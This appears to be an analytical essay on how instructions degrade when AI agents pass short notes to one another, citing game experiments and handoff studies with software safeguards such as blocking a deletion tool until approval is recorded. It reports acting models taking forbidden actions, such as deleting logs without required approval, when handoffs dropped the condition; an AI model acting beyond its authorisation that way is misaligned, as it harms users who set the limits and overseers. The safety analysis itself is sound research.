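The experiment used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules. Across six models, the chain of notes lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

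Further versions changed one thing at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of five in the later rounds, on the ten games where its loss was greatest:

```
one agent with its whole history              4.24
new agents, each with the full record         4.29
short notes written from the full record      3.47
short notes written from the previous note    1.65
```

Changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once lost 0.82 points, and compressing it repeatedly lost another 1.82, about 70% of the total. Across all 56 games the loss was smaller, 0.64 points, and writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of it. Asking for a better-organised note hardly helped.

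Liu isolates the handoff more fully than the other studies, but the notes contain rules that the agents had to discover, not instructions somebody gave them. Much of the loss arose because no single writer had seen enough to work out a rule. An agent passing on "once Ana has approved it" already has the whole condition, so it could lose much less. The advice to go back to the original applies in both cases, and it is easy to follow for an instruction because the harness can attach the user's exact words to every brief.

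### Fields, checks and the missing proof

Keeping channels apart therefore still helps when the reader is a language model. A harness could carry the user's request in fields that no agent rewrites:

```
target       old logs
status       do not delete yet
condition    approval from Ana
meanwhile    ask Ana
```

The round-trip condition applies when ordinary software copies these fields, which it can do exactly, but not when a model reads them. Reliability then has to be estimated from trials, which is unnecessary for a bound parameter in SQL. In Sun and colleagues' repaired handoffs, the acting model recognised the requirement in 99.2% of 128 runs and never chose a forbidden action. That is an excellent result, but even if the runs were independent, zero forbidden actions in 128 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

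Checking the result also works with language models. The harness could block the deletion tool until Ana's approval is on record, whatever the agent has understood. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, built in ordinary software. It works equally well against a planted instruction and a careless brief, but it only covers conditions written in a form that software can test.

A check on the final action can hide damage to the handoff. When Sun and colleagues left the 64 handoffs unrepaired but told the acting model to check for authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The requirement was still weakened or missing in 95.3% of the handoffs, so another agent that received the same text without the reminder could take a forbidden action.
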